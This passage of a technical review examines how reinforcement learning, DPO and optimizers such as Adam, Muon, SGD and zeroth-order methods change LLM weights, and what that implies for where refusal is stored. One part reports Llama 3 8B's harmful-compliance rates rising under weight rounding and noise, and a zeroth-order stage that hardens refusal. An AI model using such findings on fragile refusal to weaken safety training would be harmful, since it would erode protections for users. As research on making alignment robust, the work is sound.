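| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | 36.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
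| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | 91.7% | Zhu and colleagues |

The table compares finished models, which differ in more than the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers left 91.2 per cent of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left less than 8 per cent unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main factor in how many weights change is how closely the training data resemble what the model already writes.

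The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over layers and matrices. The normalization gains were an exception and hardly changed at all.

### Why so few weights change

Rounding explains much of why most weights stay the same during RL. Models usually run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears. Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026). At each RL step, about 99 per cent of weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 per cent were unchanged after rounding.

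Adam contributes because it moves most weights by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of their gradients. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.0005 needs a change of about 0.000002 to register, so one step can be enough. A weight of 0.02 needs about 0.00008, or 26 steps in the same direction. A normalization gain near 1 would need about 1,300 steps, which may be why the gains appear frozen.

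Developers often keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up until they are large enough to change the less precise weights. Without that copy, the small steps are lost, so number precision determines which weights can change. Shiromani (2026) found in *What a Weight Update Buys* that 99 per cent of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B could never change at a learning rate of 0.0000005, and 36 to 46 per cent could not at a rate 100 times higher.

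The size of a weight change does not reliably indicate how much behaviour changes. Shiromani compared each training stage with a random weight change of the same size, measuring how far the next-token probabilities shifted. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by about 15 per cent of their overall size and had about five times the effect of a random change. DPO changed them by a thousandth or less and had 400 to 23,000 times the effect of a random change of the same size.

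### Replacing Adam in reinforcement learning

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of optimizers, training the same Qwen3 models with RL on mathematics problems and tuning the learning rate for each optimizer.

| Optimizer | Weights changed, Qwen3-8B | Weights changed, Qwen3-1.7B | Average score, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 8.7% | 8.9% | 69.5 |
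| RMSProp | 13.5% | 13.6% | 71.1 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.01% | 0.06% | 67.3 |
| SGD | 0.01% | 0.06% | 70.0 |

SGD matched AdamW's score but visibly changed less than 1% as many weights. AdamW and RMSProp both adapt the step size for each weight, which enlarges steps that rounding would otherwise erase.

The SGD percentages may be too low, because this study also used the fixed threshold of 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only about 0.000008 apart, so a small weight can change without being counted.

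The comparison shows that very different sets of weight changes can produce about the same skill. It covers only mathematics, coding and puzzles, so we can't tell from it whether the same is true of refusal, or whether refusal would end up in different channels.

### Do updates avoid the dominant directions?

A weight matrix has a few strong patterns (its largest singular values and their directions) and many weak ones. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its strong patterns alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. It also barely rotated the strongest directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. The same results appeared in two Llama 3 8B models trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO, a related method.

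Rounding could explain part of this, because principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need bigger changes for their rounded values to move. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision amplifies an existing preference rather than causing it, and the rotation measurements support their argument. But supervised fine-tuning moves the weights much further in total, so it would rotate the strong directions more even with no preference for them. A fairer test would compare changes of equal size.

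Five RL runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, the overlap between two runs (weights changed in both, divided by weights changed in either) was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the attention output matrix. In the usual storage layout, these rows and columns correspond to channels inside the attention heads. Zhu and colleagues saw no clear trend across residual channels, which is weak evidence that RL's visible changes are not concentrated in particular ones.

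The paper tests whether the pretrained weights cause this overlap by rotating or reordering parts of two attention layers without changing what the model computes. In those layers, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance. The paper calls this strong causal evidence, but some of the drop is automatic. By the permutation argument, swapping two heads also swaps the changes that training makes to them. Unless the comparison first undoes the swap, the overlap falls even though nothing about learning has changed.

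In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found that alignment updates to the query and key matrices tend to lie along the directions in which the matrices' inputs vary most. This result and Zhu and colleagues' can both hold, despite appearing to conflict, because directions that are strong in the activations need not be strong in the weights. Updates to the output matrices looked nearly random relative to the directions used for predicting words. The pattern was the same for every training objective the researchers applied to one checkpoint, and it also appeared late in pretraining.

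Researchers also disagree about how many patterns an RL update contains. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found updates with over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, whereas *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) treats them as low-rank. This is partly because "low-rank" can be defined in different ways. An update with one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1 has a rank of 100, but a single pattern holds 99 per cent of its squared size. Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, however. In the optimizer comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues counted only the patterns needed to reach 99 per cent of the squared size, and AdamW's updates to Qwen3-8B still used 88 per cent of the possible number, compared with 26 per cent for SGD's.

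All of these studies measured weights, which may not show where an alignment behaviour sits or how robust it is, since Ruscio and Thompson found that training any single group of matrices still worked. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer to measuring location. It compares an aligned model with its unaligned counterpart and traces refusal mainly to feed-forward layers and blocks in the middle of the network. Repeating that analysis on models aligned with different optimizers would address the question directly.

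### How an optimizer could favour outlier channels

The alignment optimizer could plausibly affect which channels a behaviour uses. A weight's gradient is an error signal multiplied by the weight's input, so weights that read an outlier channel get large gradients. SGD moves those weights the most, while Adam makes the step sizes more even across weights.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove a result that makes this concrete. They consider a single linear layer that starts at zero and must turn one input x into one target y. SignGD, a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, and a simplified Muon reach different solutions:

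SignGD: W = y × sign(x)ᵀ / (sum of |x| over channels)

Muon: W = y × xᵀ / (sum of x² over channels)

Suppose the input has one outlier, x = (20, 1, 1, 1), and the target is 1.

| Optimizer | Weights | Outlier's share of squared length | Outlier's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignGD | 0.043 on every channel | 25% | 87% |
| Muon | 0.050 on the outlier, 0.0025 on the others | 99% | 99% |

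Plain gradient descent reaches the same solution as Muon here, because every gradient is a multiple of x. So a layer trained with Adam may rely less on an existing outlier channel than one trained with Muon or SGD, even though Adam tends to create such channels in pretraining. The outlier still supplies most of the output in both cases.

A real model has many inputs, weights that don't start at zero, and normalization gains that may shrink an outlier before it reaches the layer, so the example gives a hypothesis about refusal rather than a prediction. Researchers could test it by safety-training a model with each optimizer and counting the weight changes for each residual channel.

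### Low-rank adapters and mismatched optimizers

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits what any optimizer can do. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

new W = W + scale × B × A

In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column. If W writes to the residual stream, the adapter can add only one direction to it, which training determines. B normally starts at zero, so Adam's first step gives every channel with a nonzero gradient the same magnitude, which spreads the new direction more evenly across channels than a random one. Later steps can change this, and researchers could measure by how much.

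Zhu and colleagues compared LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter in the strongest directions of the weight matrix W. In RL, PiSSA was not clearly better than LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. They take this as further evidence that RL works best outside W's strongest directions.

LoRA also helps when the fine-tuning optimizer differs from the pretraining optimizer. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, then fine-tuned each with Adam and, separately, with Muon. Both models had lower perplexity when fine-tuned with the optimizer used in pretraining. LoRA shrank the gap between matched and mismatched optimizers by 78 per cent for the Adam-pretrained model and 39 per cent for the Muon-pretrained model.

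They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which Meta pretrained with Adam, on mathematics, then tested it on common-sense questions to measure forgetting.

| Fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B | Maths accuracy | Common-sense average |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 63.5% |
| Adam, all weights | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Muon, all weights | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Adam, LoRA | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Muon, LoRA | 59.6% | 56.9% |

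Models trained with Muon learned less mathematics than those trained with Adam and forgot slightly more. Most of the forgetting also happened with the matching optimizer, so the mismatch explains only a small part of it. When all weights could change, Muon turned them 5.6 to 7.4 times further from their original direction than Adam did on the mathematics and coding tasks, measured by cosine distance. With LoRA, Muon turned the weights less than Adam did.

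Later findings differ on how serious the mismatch is. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* also found that matching optimizers reduces forgetting. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found little evidence that switching does lasting harm. At 1.2 billion parameters, using Muon more in supervised fine-tuning generally improved results, regardless of which optimizer was used in pretraining, and Muon stayed competitive on Adam-pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters.

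*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that, in models with 60 million parameters, AdamW was always better for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models, but neither optimizer was consistently better for Muon-pretrained ones. The Muon result conflicts with the clear advantage for Muon that Qu and colleagues found in their Muon-pretrained model. Differences in model size and in the tests used may explain the conflict. One study measured perplexity on ordinary text, while the other measured how much a model forgets while learning mathematics.

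This work measures performance and forgetting of general knowledge. Refusal may fade at a different rate, and none of these results shows where in the model refusal would sit.

### Do Muon and Adam learn different features?

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image models and GPT-2-style language models of 124 and 354 million parameters from scratch. The models trained with Muon performed better than those trained with Adam on corrupted images and text, and after further training on new tasks. Their activations also had a higher effective rank, meaning their variation was spread more evenly over many directions.

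*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. In one toy task, a linear network had to learn the same simple mapping for seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD, it also got the other 35 right, whereas with a simplified Muon it solved those 14 and failed on most of the rest. The Muon-trained network had apparently memorized the 14 combinations separately, and its hidden layer had a higher effective rank than the task needed.

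Both studies associate Muon with a higher effective rank, which helped in one and accompanied poor generalization in the other. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the toy comparison is mostly with SGD, which Ruan and colleagues left out of their language experiments because it trains language models poorly. The usefulness of separate features also depends on the task, since extra directions may help a model adapt to something new but hurt when several tasks share one solution.

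Refusal could be such a case. A model might use one direction to refuse requests about weapons, fraud and malware, or learn a separate direction for each. If the toy result carries over, safety training with Muon would produce more separate directions than training with SGD. Neither study tested an alignment behaviour, and Ruan and colleagues measured robustness to corrupted inputs, not to attempts to break refusal. Effective rank, like the participation ratio, cannot show which channels the features use.

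### Zeroth-order safety training

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, did test the optimizer's effect on an alignment behaviour. They used zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient by trying out small random changes to the weights. For a random vector v and a small number β,

estimated gradient = v × [loss(w + βv) − loss(w − βv)] / 2β

On average, this estimate follows the slope of the loss averaged over nearby weights, so it favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but changing a weight by s raises the loss by 50s² in one and 0.5s² in the other. Random changes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 then raise the first loss by 0.5 on average and the second by 0.005.

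The method is too slow to use for all of safety training, so Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short zeroth-order stage that took 13 per cent as long. They chose which layers to update in this stage by adding noise to each layer in turn, rounding each layer in turn, and picking the layers where these changes raised the safety loss most. They then used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to measure how often the model complied with harmful requests.

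| Disturbance | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Noise in weights | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Noise in activations | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The zeroth-order stage added a clear gain when both weights and activations were rounded, and small gains elsewhere that might be noise. Extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit, because in a separate comparison, 100 ordinary steps followed by 10 zeroth-order steps gave lower average compliance under every disturbance than 110 ordinary steps did.

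Liu and colleagues also prove that one zeroth-order step can reduce the damage from random weight changes. They assume that ordinary training has brought the gradient to zero, which is unlikely after 100 steps, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

These results measure how robust refusal is, but they don't show whether its location changed. The layer test identifies where a disturbance does the most damage, which need not be where the refusal direction forms. Refusal can also become more robust without moving. In the threshold model of refusal that Xu and colleagues used, a wider margin would make flipped decisions rarer even if the direction and its channels stayed the same. Researchers could test for a change by computing the refusal direction before and after the zeroth-order stage and comparing its layer and channel weights.
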